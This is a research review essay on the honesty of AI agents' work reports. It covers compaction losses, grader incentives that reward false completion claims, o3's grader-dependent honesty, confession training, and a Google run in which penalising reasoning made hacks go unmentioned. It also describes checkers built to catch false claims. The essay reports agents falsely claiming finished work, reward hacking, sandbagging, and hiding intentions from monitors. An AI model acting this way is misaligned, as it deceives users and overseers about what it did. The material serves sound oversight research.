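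Even a correct and approved account can mislead an agent that uses it for a different task. In *After the Fix*, Zhang and Lin (2026) gave agents records of earlier tasks whose results had passed review. In one financial task, the user asked for a calculation that discounted cash flows from the middle of each year. The agent did this correctly but then chose the year-end version, because the notes described that method as approved by the user. The user had approved it for the previous task. If the notes had recorded what the approval was for, the agent would have had a better chance of noticing that it didn't apply.

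Zhang and Lin also found that adding the log of successful actions to a summary raised the success rate on the next task from 56% to 67% in one set of office tasks and from 40% to 52% in another. In the second set, agents with only the summary did worse than agents without any notes, which succeeded 47% of the time.

### From agent readers to human readers

None of these experiments gave the notes to a person. The results about what the notes contain apply most directly to human readers, because a person can't find a fact in a summary that omits it. Omissions can also affect the final report, because after several compactions the agent writing it may know about the early work only through summaries. If those summaries dropped an instruction not to delete emails, the agent could truthfully list the emails it deleted without knowing that it should also mention breaking an instruction.

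The user might notice that a note is damaged, because they gave the original instruction and may remember it. People also know things about their own projects that never appear in the logs. The rate at which agents act wrongly on a damaged note is therefore a poor estimate of how often people would.

The savings in effort don't carry over to human reviewers either. The complete log was the most useful handoff for KC and Budathoki's agents, but the typical starting prompt that included it was about 87,000 characters long, which would take a person roughly an hour to read even if it were ordinary prose. A note can also serve the next agent well but leave out what a reviewer needs, such as the reasons for choosing Flask.

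Liu modelled the chains on a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues, in which people played unfamiliar video games for two lives each and left a message for the next player. The human chains did about as well as individuals with unlimited lives. But the human players could pass on a route through the game, which Liu's changing layouts prevented, and many of Liu's worlds take more than one life to understand. Liu's worlds also have a graphical version that people can play, so researchers could run the same chains with people and compare the losses directly.

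## Does training reward honest records?

Compaction can explain why a report leaves things out, but many false claims come from agents that still have the evidence in their context. In OverclaimBench, every file could fit in the agents' context, which also showed which files they had opened. Training is a likely cause. If a grader gives more credit for "everything is done" than for "I couldn't finish", and sometimes accepts the first claim when it is false, agents will learn to make it.

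### When a false claim pays

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a high score. The score may come from a program that runs tests, another model that reads the result, or a person.

Suppose a model fails at a task 100 times. It reports the failure in 95 attempts and claims success in the other five, and the grader accepts three of those claims. Those three attempts get full marks, so the model will make false claims slightly more often in the next round of training. This can happen without anyone intending it or the model planning it.

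Let R be the reward for a claim of success that the grader accepts, r the reward for honestly admitting failure, C the penalty for a false claim that the grader catches, and d the probability of catching it. On average, a false claim earns (1 − d)R − dC, so it pays when

(1 − d)R − dC > r

Solving for d gives the level of detection below which false claims pay:

d < (R − r) / (R + C)

Suppose an uncaught false claim earns R = 1, a caught one loses C = 0.5, and an honest admission earns r = 0.2. If the grader catches 30% of false claims, a false claim earns 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 on average. That is more than an admission earns, so training pushes the model towards false claims. If the grader catches 70%, a false claim earns −0.05 on average, and training favours admissions. The two earn the same when the grader catches 0.8 / 1.5, or about 53%, of false claims.

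| Scoring rule (invented) | R | r | C | Detection needed before honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 53% |
| Pass or fail, with no penalty for false claims | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| More credit for admissions | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 27% |
| Heavier penalty | 1 | 0.2 | 3 | 20% |

Under the pass-or-fail rule, an admission scores zero, the same as a false claim that the grader catches. A false claim therefore has a higher expected score than an admission unless the grader is certain to catch it.

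Longer tasks make the problem worse if d falls as the trajectory grows. A grader that finds a skipped step 70% of the time in a two-page log may find it 30% of the time in a thousand-page log. With the example's numbers, the same scoring rule would reward honesty on the short task and false claims on the long one.

Raising r, the reward for admitting failure, also weakens the incentive to try. When r is 0.2, an agent with a 30% chance of solving a task can expect 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.44, if it tries and reports honestly, compared with 0.2 if it gives up immediately. If r were 0.9, it could expect 0.93 from trying and 0.9 from giving up. Even a small penalty for long attempts would then make giving up the better choice.

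All this assumes that the score depends on what the agent writes. In many programming tasks, the score comes only from automated tests of the code, so the agent gets the same score whether its report is true or false. How much a company's training encourages false reports therefore depends on how many of its graders read the reports and what evidence those graders check them against.

### Demonstrated causes and plausible ones

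o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, sometimes claimed actions it had not taken, reported unfinished tasks as complete, or made up past experiences. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) offers two explanations for such behaviour. A model may pick it up from deceptive text in its original training data, or it may learn during reinforcement learning to trick fallible graders, because successful tricks earn a high reward. This is an informed account from the company that trained o3, but the card describes no experiment that separates the two causes.

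An older paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), showed the effect with human graders. Wen and colleagues trained models on rewards meant to reflect human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge the answers. After training, people approved wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming tasks. The models had become more convincing but not more accurate. They are now several generations old, but people reviewing agents' work are still short of time.

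*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reinforcement learning makes a model's behaviour depend on what it believes the grader wants, which the paper calls reward-seeking. This is hard to detect by observing the model, because a reward-seeking model behaves like an honest one whenever it believes the grader rewards honesty. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed.

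Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task.

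The experimenters avoided stating the grader's preference directly in the prompt because models may recognise this as a test. When they did state it to GPT-5.5, the model treated this as a test and followed the user's preference instead.

They applied the method to two checkpoints, or saved versions, from a part of o3's training that was for capabilities and included no safety training.

| o3 checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
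|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader would reward. Its 87% was close to its rate before it read any of the documents, so it apparently already behaved as if completion earned more reward. The early checkpoint broke more promises before reading the documents than after reading either set. The table is therefore good evidence that o3's honesty came to depend more on its beliefs about the grader, but poor evidence that training made o3 more dishonest overall.

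A second set of tests used preferences unrelated to honesty, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its behaviour changed much less when the documents described a conflict between the preferences of users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved. Training had apparently made it more sensitive to graders in particular. In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues compared an open-weight model with a version that others had trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original and 86 in the cheating version.

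The promise test covers one training run of a model from 2025. It also forces a choice that an ordinary work report doesn't, since an agent can usually describe both what it finished and what it didn't. Højmark and colleagues cite some evidence from newer models in Anthropic's system cards. A monitor that reads a model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

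Bugs in training provide another kind of evidence, because they can link a false impression of the work to a specific fault in the reward. A passage that appears to come from OpenAI, which Jayjader quotes on a web forum, describes an error that accidentally rewarded superficial use of web tools. GPT-5.1 learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. According to the passage, this made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour at release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the system card for a later model, lists a deceptive use of the calculator among the problems found in GPT-5.1.

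Yang and colleagues cite a similar case in Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict what an agent's tools would return. It learned to insert assurances of success into its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate.

These cases show that reinforcement learning can produce false or conditional honesty, but it is unknown whether this accounts for most of the false reports that developers receive. *Why do models task game*, which mainly studies DeepSeek V4 Pro, finds that a model's reasoning often contains no plan to deceive before it misrepresents its work. Typically, the model thinks something like "Let me summarize what I've done." Across many models, those that cheated more on agent tasks also made up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command-line tool that doesn't exist. This correlation might reflect a general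 tendency to produce plausible text, or the priorities of the companies that trained the models.

A company could measure how much the reward affects false reporting by training two copies of a model on the same tasks with different graders. One grader accepts the final report without checking it, while the other checks it against the tool log. Any later difference in false reports between the copies would come from the grader.

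### Rewarding admission on impossible tasks

In response to o3's false claims, OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for saying so. Some coding tasks required a network connection or hardware that the agent didn't have, and others were too large to finish. In some browsing tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools or made them return errors. Other requests lacked something essential, such as the image the user was asking about.

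When designers use impossible tasks, they know that no agent could have succeeded, so they can reward agents generously for admitting failure without encouraging them to give up on ordinary tasks.

| OpenAI's test | Measure | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | Deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Browsing with broken tools | Deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
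| Questions about a missing image | Deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench, a set of unanswerable questions | Recall (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

The big improvements came on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. The score on AbstentionBench, which outside researchers designed, improved by only nine points. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the new training, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways.

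OpenAI also used a monitor to check for deception in the reasoning behind a large set of responses from real conversations. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's. The lower rate is encouraging because OpenAI didn't construct these conversations to resemble the training. But such a monitor may miss a false summary that the model wrote without planning to deceive anyone.

GPT-5's training had evidently not made it more honest than o3 on every test. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* includes a test that gives the model a goal and checks whether it reports a false value. GPT-5 did so in 3% of runs and o3 in none. With a more forceful goal, the rates were 21% and 1%. On Apollo's other tests, o3 was more deceptive than GPT-5, and its average deception rate was higher.

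This remedy may not carry over well to long tasks. OpenAI did include tasks that were too large to finish, which are the closest match. But on a long task that can be finished, an agent more often does most of the work and skips some of it, and the grader doesn't have a list of what was skipped. Rewarding every admission would also reward agents for admitting to gaps that don't exist. In Smyth and colleagues' tests, the GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released long after it introduced this training, still misled readers in at least 90% of their incomplete reviews.

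A developer could extend the method by having software record the gaps in the agent's work. In a file review, for instance, the harness can list the files the agent never opened, and the grader can reward the agent for naming them. This would be much harder for gaps such as untested assumptions, because no program tracks them.

### Confessions

Another approach is to leave the ordinary report alone and ask for a second one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 that the company trained to write a "confession" after its main answer. A system message asks for it, and it has three parts:

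1. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have followed.
2. For each one, it states whether the answer complied, and gives its evidence.
3. It describes any uncertainties and difficult judgment calls.

During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. If a model cheats on a test and then admits to it, it keeps any reward it got by cheating and also gets the reward for the confession.

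In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why they expect a model to tell the truth even to a judge it could fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of passing a programming task's tests honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so cheating earns more reward. In its confession, denying that it cheated might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But an honest confession might convince the judge 90% of the time, because the model can easily show how it cheated.

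If a is the probability that the judge accepts an honest confession, and d the probability that it catches a false denial, honesty pays when

a > 1 − d

This condition has no r because an honest confession can earn the full reward. In an ordinary report, admitting a failure usually means giving up the reward for success.

OpenAI tested the idea with a deliberately weak judge. Users asked for texts with set sentence lengths, such as alternating 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the judge accepted the count. As training went on, the judge became less accurate about whether the answers followed the instructions. The same judge scored the confessions, yet these became more accurate, until they reported nearly every failure. Pointing out a miscounted sentence is easy, and so is checking it once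 someone has pointed it out.

On average across OpenAI's tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of responses. This figure doesn't show what share of violations went unconfessed, because that depends on how often the model broke instructions. If it did so in 20% of responses, it failed to confess 22% of its violations, but if it did so in 80%, it failed to confess only 5.5%.

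Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. After training, a model that had misbehaved was much more likely to state clearly that it had failed an instruction, whereas before it often said it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because it already rarely confessed to things it hadn't done.

Results seemed to get worse on one test, which checked whether the model would fail on purpose when told that a high score would prevent its deployment. In most of the missed cases, the trained model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly give the threat as its reason. The design-note experiments showed a similar gap between what models did and the reasons they gave.

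Most of the other missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. That is reassuring about the model's intent but much less so about long tasks, where an agent may not remember or notice what it skipped. A model that restates a faulty proof in its correct form, for example, believes it has nothing to confess.

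Barak and colleagues think a model may confess more accurately than an outside monitor because it can draw on its own internal activity from when it did the work. It can do this only for text still in its context window, so it would lose this advantage for any text that compaction removes.

A critic on LessWrong, in *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, doubts that the approach will last. The critic accepts that honesty is probably the easiest option now, but argues that this depends on models being bad at predicting which lies will succeed. If a model writes "this is fine", the judge has no admission to check and must examine the whole answer. In the formula, d then falls towards zero, so even a very credible honest confession may earn less than a denial. The objection is strongest for long tasks, where examining the whole answer means reading a full day's log. OpenAI's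 results can't settle the matter because they come from a small-scale proof of concept.

An advantage of the method is that nobody needs to know the truth in advance. Barak and colleagues therefore propose adding confessions to all of OpenAI's production training, not only to special honesty tests. That training could include long agent tasks. Using confessions this widely would also give a model less chance to learn that honesty matters only in situations that look like tests.

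Some evidence also suggests that training a model to admit one kind of fault can make it more willing to admit others. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions, and the models then became more willing to admit to hidden objectives. The paper also warns that confession training might make a model's normal work worse, because it changes the parameters the model uses for that work. It proposes training the honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that is switched off while the main model works.

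For a reviewer, the main limitation is that confessions don't correct the main answer. OpenAI found that models sometimes confessed to behaviour they had hidden there. A developer who receives only the main answer doesn't see the confession, so whoever runs the agent has to request it and deliver it with the work.

### Teaching reasons

Training on impossible tasks and training on confessions both reward particular kinds of statement. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) describes an attempt to influence a model's behaviour more generally by training it on principles and the reasons for them. In experiments on older Claude models, training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. It also helped to train on stories about AIs that behave well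 and on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve the results of separate audits. A model trained to be honest about a fixed set of broken tools and missing files may likewise learn to admit only those problems, which would fit GPT-5's small gain on AbstentionBench.

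Principles are attractive for long tasks because nobody can foresee every way a week of work might be left incomplete. But the experiments measured behaviour in dilemmas and audits, and did not count false claims in work reports. A company would also keep training its model on tasks with fallible graders. Højmark and colleagues studied that kind of training without safety training, so their results can't show whether a model would keep following its principles through it.

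### A penalty on written reasoning

Admissions are useful only as long as agents keep making them. In October 2026, Google described an incident that showed how training can suppress them by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the incident to explain why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

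A penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, had accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well as its solution. This happened in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of the run:

- Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent.
- Features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common.
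- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The problem grew, but someone who monitored only the wording would have thought it had shrunk by more than half. If the 26% reflects the number of hacks, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have increased from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different measures.

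Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop.

OpenAI researchers had already created the same problem deliberately in *CoT Monitoring*, where they based part of an agent's reward on a monitor's verdict on its reasoning. Agents became more capable and better aligned with a little of this training, but with more of it they learned to hide their intentions and continued to cheat.

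The same thing could happen with handoff records. Suppose a company trains its agent on reviewers' decisions, and the reviewers reject every pull request in which the agent admits in the description that it skipped a test. The agent can get more of its work accepted by running the tests or by not mentioning that it skipped them, and leaving out a sentence takes much less work. The reviewers' rejections reduce r, the reward for honest admission in the reward formula.

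A safer rule would penalise the skipped test whenever the tool log shows it, whether or not the description mentions it. The agent would then receive no extra penalty for disclosing it. However, some shortcuts leave no clear trace in the log, and the agent's admission may be the only evidence of them. Penalising the admission in those cases would spare the company one bad pull request, but the company could lose its only warning about later ones.

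Reports and reasoning are different enough that Google's percentages won't carry over from one to the other. An agent writes its report for a reader, and graders may have scored similar reports throughout training, while developers try not to score the reasoning. If admissions are never penalised, an agent could take any shortcut as long as it admitted doing so. Developers who use confession training accept this risk and rely on other graders to discourage the shortcuts.

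### Using a detector as the grader

A more direct remedy would be to check each claim against the tool log with an automatic detector and lower the agent's reward for false ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that a detector like theirs could supply this feedback at scale, identifying the claim, the discrepancy and the record that shows it. They also warn that agents might learn to evade the detector, and they have not tested its effect on training.

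A detector could make false claims earn less than honest admissions, even without a penalty. FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims in the sample. At that rate, if an undetected false claim earns R = 1 and an honest admission earns r = 0.2, a false claim would earn 0.13 on average.

That 87% comes from reports by agents that had never trained against the detector, and training might change which false claims they make. In an invented example, agents make 100 false claims. Eighty are about simple facts, such as test results, and the detector catches 95% of them. The other 20 are vague assurances that a feature works, of which it catches 55%, making 87% overall. The simple false claims earn less on average than admissions, so training soon discourages them. But a vague assurance still earns 0.45 on average, more than twice as much as an admission. If agents give up only the simple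 false claims, the detector will catch 55% of those that remain.

Models have found such weaknesses before. Besides Qwen-AgentWorld, Yang and colleagues mention SALMON, a project whose assistant learned to end its answers by declaring them helpful or perfect. The developers had to add a principle against the assistant judging its own performance. Such tactics don't always work, though. In another experiment they cite, persuasive text with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons judged by a version of GPT-4.

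In OpenAI's experiment with miscounted sentences, the model fooled the weak judge about its answers but became more honest in its confessions, which is a point in favour of training with imperfect judges. The difference probably depends on whether telling the truth is easier than finding a falsehood that the judge will miss. Admitting that a sentence has the wrong number of words is easy, but an agent that doesn't know why a program crashed may find it easier to write an explanation that nobody can check.

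### Excessive hedging and separate scores

Even a detector that no agent could fool might make reports less useful. If training punishes only false claims, an agent can avoid punishment by making fewer claims or hedging every one.

False alarms would add to the pressure. In one report, an agent wrote that installing a package had generated package-lock.json. The file had not existed before, and the installation, which succeeded, normally creates it. The human annotators accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had never checked that the file was there. An agent trained on this verdict might learn to run a quick check, which would be an improvement, or it might learn not to mention the file.

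If an accurate claim earns b, a flagged one costs C, and the detector wrongly flags a share f of accurate claims, stating a true fact pays only when

(1 − f)b > fC

If a grader gives 0.05 for each statement it accepts, deducts 5 for each one it flags as false, and wrongly flags 2% of true statements (roughly FaithDetector's false-alarm rate), a true statement gains 0.049 and loses 0.1 on average. The agent therefore scores higher by leaving it out. Heavy penalties for false claims work only if the grader also gives substantial credit for useful information.

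To detect this problem, Yang and colleagues propose giving an evaluator several reports about the same work, including one that hedges too much. Their example is the agent that counted an unfinished button among seven places with a new tooltip. If the other six were correct, the comparison would look like this:

| Report | False claims | Completed places reported | Unfinished button disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
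| Overstated: "Seven locations updated" | 1 | 6 | No |
| Faithful: names the six and says that the button still needs its tooltip | 0 | 6 | Yes |
| Over-hedged: "Some tooltips may need further checking" | 0 | 0 | No |

A grader that only counts false claims would give the faithful and over-hedged reports the same score. The work is identical in all three cases, so the task scores should be the same and only the report scores should differ.

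Yang and colleagues recommend keeping these scores separate. If a company added them together, an agent could make up for unfinished work with a good report, or for a false report with good work. A combined score would also hide a change like the one in Google's run, where the model's wording improved while its behaviour got worse. With separate scores, a developer could see that an agent had become better at programming but no more truthful about its work.

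Separate scores show the difference, but a company still has to decide how to use them in training. Yang and colleagues propose training agents on the same tasks with and without feedback on individual claims. This would show whether the feedback makes reports more faithful and whether it reduces how much agents get done. The evaluation should use some human checks and a different detector from the one used in training, because an agent that has learned to evade the training detector will still score as honest on it. To cover long tasks, the experiment would also need runs that exceed the context window, with gaps that software recorded as the work happened.

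## Can false records be caught by checking them against other evidence?

However a company trains its agents, some reports will still contain false claims. A reviewer can look for them by comparing each claim with evidence that the agent did not compose. Take an invented report from an agent that worked on a shop's website:

> The sign-up and reset pages now reject passwords shorter than 12 characters. All 48 tests pass. The change is live.

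A person or a program can check it in four steps:

1. Split the report into separate claims. This one makes four, because the first sentence covers two pages.
2. Find the tool results that bear on each claim, such as the diff or the test output.
3. Make sure that the results match the claim. They have to concern the same object (the reset page, say), the same version of the code, and the conditions the claim covers.
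4. Label the claim supported, contradicted or unresolved.

| Claim | What the log contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The sign-up page rejects short passwords | The final version rejected an 11-character password | Supported |
| The reset page rejects short passwords | The page's final code still has the old minimum of 8 | Contradicted |
| All 48 tests pass | "48 passed", but the agent edited the code afterwards | Unresolved |
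| The change is live | Nothing, because another system handles deployment | Unresolved |

The agent had real evidence about the tests but applied it to a newer version of the code. Yang and colleagues would count that claim as unfaithful because it goes beyond what the records support. They leave a claim unresolved only when they can't tell from the records whether it is true, as with the deployment here.

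A careless check can match a claim to the wrong evidence. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a citation and a log can each be valid but belong to a different claim, run or version. Each claim also needs its own label. In one experiment in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 verdicts were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts and 11 others went beyond the authorised scope.

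A reviewer can often settle an unresolved claim by looking at the result itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends checking the state directly in the system that owns it. To check whether the password change is live, the reviewer would submit a short password to the public website. *VeriCUA* (2026) automates this kind of inspection for agents that operate a computer or phone. In one case, an agent that was supposed to record one video recorded three clips and claimed success. Two AI judges accepted the claim, but the tool checked the device's media store and found the extra clips.

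### Testing an automatic checker

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, to automate the comparison with the log. It receives the complete report and the trajectory up to that point, but not later events such as a user complaint. It picks out the checkable claims, compares them with the records, and gives its evidence and reasons for each judgment. Its instructions draw on the kinds of false claim that the researchers had found in earlier reports.

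The baseline was the same model with a one-line request, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" It could also read and search the trajectory. The test covered 2,356 claims from 409 real reports.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of unfaithful claims it flagged) | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| Precision (share of its flags that were correct) | 90.93% | 78.75% |
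| False alarms (share of faithful claims it flagged) | 2.24% | 4.17% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), and macro-F1 averages the scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. The improvement of 12.64 points has a 95% confidence interval of 9.71 to 15.49, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. For example, FaithDetector caught the false claim about infinite scroll, while the baseline found nothing clearly wrong in that report. Since both methods used the same model, the gain must come from how FaithDetector directs the search, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the list of error types.

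The test excluded claims that the human annotators couldn't resolve. A reviewer using the tool would also encounter such claims, and the published scores don't measure how the tool handles them.

### What happens when false claims become rarer

The usefulness of a flag depends on how common false claims are. If π is the share of claims that are unfaithful, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

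precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

About 20% of the claims in the test were unfaithful. If agents improved until only 5% were, and FaithDetector's error rates stayed the same, its results on 1,000 claims would change as follows:

| | 20% unfaithful | 5% unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims | 200 | 50 |
| Caught | 174 | 43 |
| Missed | 26 | 7 |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake | 18 | 21 |
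| Share of flags that are correct | 91% | 67% |

A third of the flags would then be false alarms, compared with more than half for the baseline. Error rates might change, because agents may stop making the obvious false claims first, leaving the ones that are hardest to detect.

A longer report is also more likely to raise a false alarm. The reports in the test had about six scored claims each. If errors are independent, an entirely faithful report of that length has a 13% chance of at least one false alarm. The chance rises to 60% with 40 claims, and a report on a week of work could easily contain that many.

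Few checkers have such a low false-alarm rate. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) tested a claim-by-claim checker on 2,335 items from public fact-checking datasets. The checker sent back 89% of the claims with contradictory, missing or mixed evidence (1,270 of 1,435), slightly better than FaithDetector's recall. But it also sent back 33% of the supported claims (295 of 900). At those rates, if 5% of claims were bad, only about 12% of the claims it sent back would be bad. Fact-checking is a different task from reading an agent's log, so these results are weak evidence about which method is better, but they show how much a checker's value depends on not sending back supported claims.

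### Links from claims to evidence

A verdict doesn't help much if the reviewer can't see where it came from. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that draws a graph of the session instead of giving a verdict, so that a reviewer can trace a claim back to its evidence.

The bottom layer of the graph contains messages, tool calls and results, which a program copies from the transcript. A language model groups these records into units of work and the units into phases, such as inspecting files or validating a result. It also links them, with labels such as "produces", "checked_by" and "supports". A reviewer who doubts a finding can follow the links from the claim to a plot, from the plot to the script that drew it, and from the script to the original output.

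In one demonstration, an agent added a path-finding function to NetworkX, a Python library, and its first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how the library's existing functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and another test, and ran a second round of tests. The final report mentioned one passing run, but the reviewer could see in the graph which run had covered the main behaviour and which the safeguard.

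Everything above the bottom layer is a model's interpretation. Kim and colleagues warn that the links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible. A mistaken "supports" link could make a false claim look well documented. Their only evidence is two worked examples. They don't report an error rate for the links or measure whether reviewers catch more with the graph than without it.

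### Signs of a false report inside the model

Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, look for evidence in the agent's own model. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents that text as a long list of numbers. Xu and colleagues take the numbers from the first step of the task, an average over the two or three steps before the report, and the step that produces the report. They join these into one list, z, and train a probe, a simple classifier, to calculate the probability that the report falsely claims completion:

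p = σ(w · z + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from labelled examples, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

They tested the probe on three small open-weight models in 3,210 runs, using the impossible tasks designed by Guo and colleagues and similar tasks that an agent could finish. The probe's AUC was 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best AI judge that read the agent's work. The probe caught 83% to 88% of the false reports, and 73% to 78% of its alarms were correct. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, so a current model might match the probe.

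The probe takes less than a fifth of a millisecond, so it can run during the task. When the estimated risk passed 50%, the harness prompted the agent to audit what it had actually obtained. In tests where the prompt pressed Qwen3-8B not to give up, this lowered its rate of false reports from 81% to 20%. Instructing the model to be honest, without the probe, lowered the rate to 33%, and combining the two lowered it to 10%.

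The method has several weaknesses. For one of the models, a probe trained without any web-research tasks did no better than chance on them, although a few labelled examples raised its AUC to 0.84. In another run, an agent invented the answer to a puzzle that its source file didn't contain, and the probe's risk estimate was only 0.04%. Each model needs its own probe, and running it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have. The probe also gives one number for the whole report, so the reviewer still has to find the false claim. The uncorrected runs in the correction experiment averaged only five to seven steps, so nobody knows whether the method works on tasks of several thousand steps.

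### Reports that carry their evidence

All these methods have to reconstruct what an agent based its claim on. The agent could supply that information itself. Yang and colleagues propose that each claim about completed or working software should name the version, the conditions the agent tested, the output that supports it and the checks that remain. Their example is the plug-in that an agent had tested only with a stand-in for the real program, and that hung when the user tried it. A report in the proposed form might contain:

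| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | The rebuilt plug-in, with its commit identifier |
| Conditions tested | Started on its own, with a stand-in for the real program |
| Supporting output | Start-up completed in 19 milliseconds |
| Remaining check | Start-up inside the real program |

The user would have known what to try next, and a checker could have gone straight to the right line of the log. Yang and colleagues propose organising progress logs the same way, separating established results and their evidence from pending checks. Nobody has tested whether such reports lead to better decisions.

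An agent can also fill in these fields wrongly, which is a reason to let software fill in as many as possible. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a harness that writes a receipt for every tool call, recording the tool, the time, the number of results and facts such as names or prices. If an email search returned three messages and the agent reports five, a program can detect the mismatch. The agent also has to label inferences, such as "Alice is worried about the deadline", to distinguish them from observations, such as "Alice sent three emails".

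When the researcher inserted errors as a test, the system caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false statements that a search had found nothing. These errors are easy to check against a receipt because each has a matching field, but no field shows whether a feature works.

### What software records about "completed" work

Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, compared agents' own status marks with the logged events in 45 GitHub Copilot working sessions from one workstation at Intel. The agent had marked 322 to-do items as completed after editing files. For 186 of them (57.8%), the log contained no check between the edit and the mark. An unchecked item may still be finished, so this isn't a rate of false claims, but it does show that readers can't assume an item marked completed was checked.

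Software can also correct records that list edits that were never made. The agent requested 3,548 edits, and 40 of them never succeeded. A tool that logged requests without checking their outcomes would have listed all 40 as made.

Even so, somebody has to write the rules that turn raw events into a field such as "checked after the last edit". The share of coding episodes that ended without a check was 42.1% under Khan and K S's first set of rules and 25.1% under their fourth. The early rules were written to detect conventional tests, but formal tests made up only 4.5% of the agent's checks in this project. The agent usually ran the program it had changed or opened the page in a browser. After a manual audit of the rules' mistakes, the estimate was 23.4% (confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%).

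A field like this would catch a common kind of false claim. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with their trajectories and found that six reports on newly built agents were unsupported. In four of the six, the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

### Attaching the session to the commit

A checker needs the log, and developers often discard it once the work is done. Several tools now save it with the code. SWE-chat, the source of the reports in FaithDetector's test, exists because developers had installed one of these tools, Entire. Entire's *Checkpoints* explains that small programs called hooks record the session as the agent works. When someone commits, the tool adds an identifier to the commit message and stores the transcript under that identifier on a separate branch. A reviewer who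 doubts a commit message can look up the session behind it.

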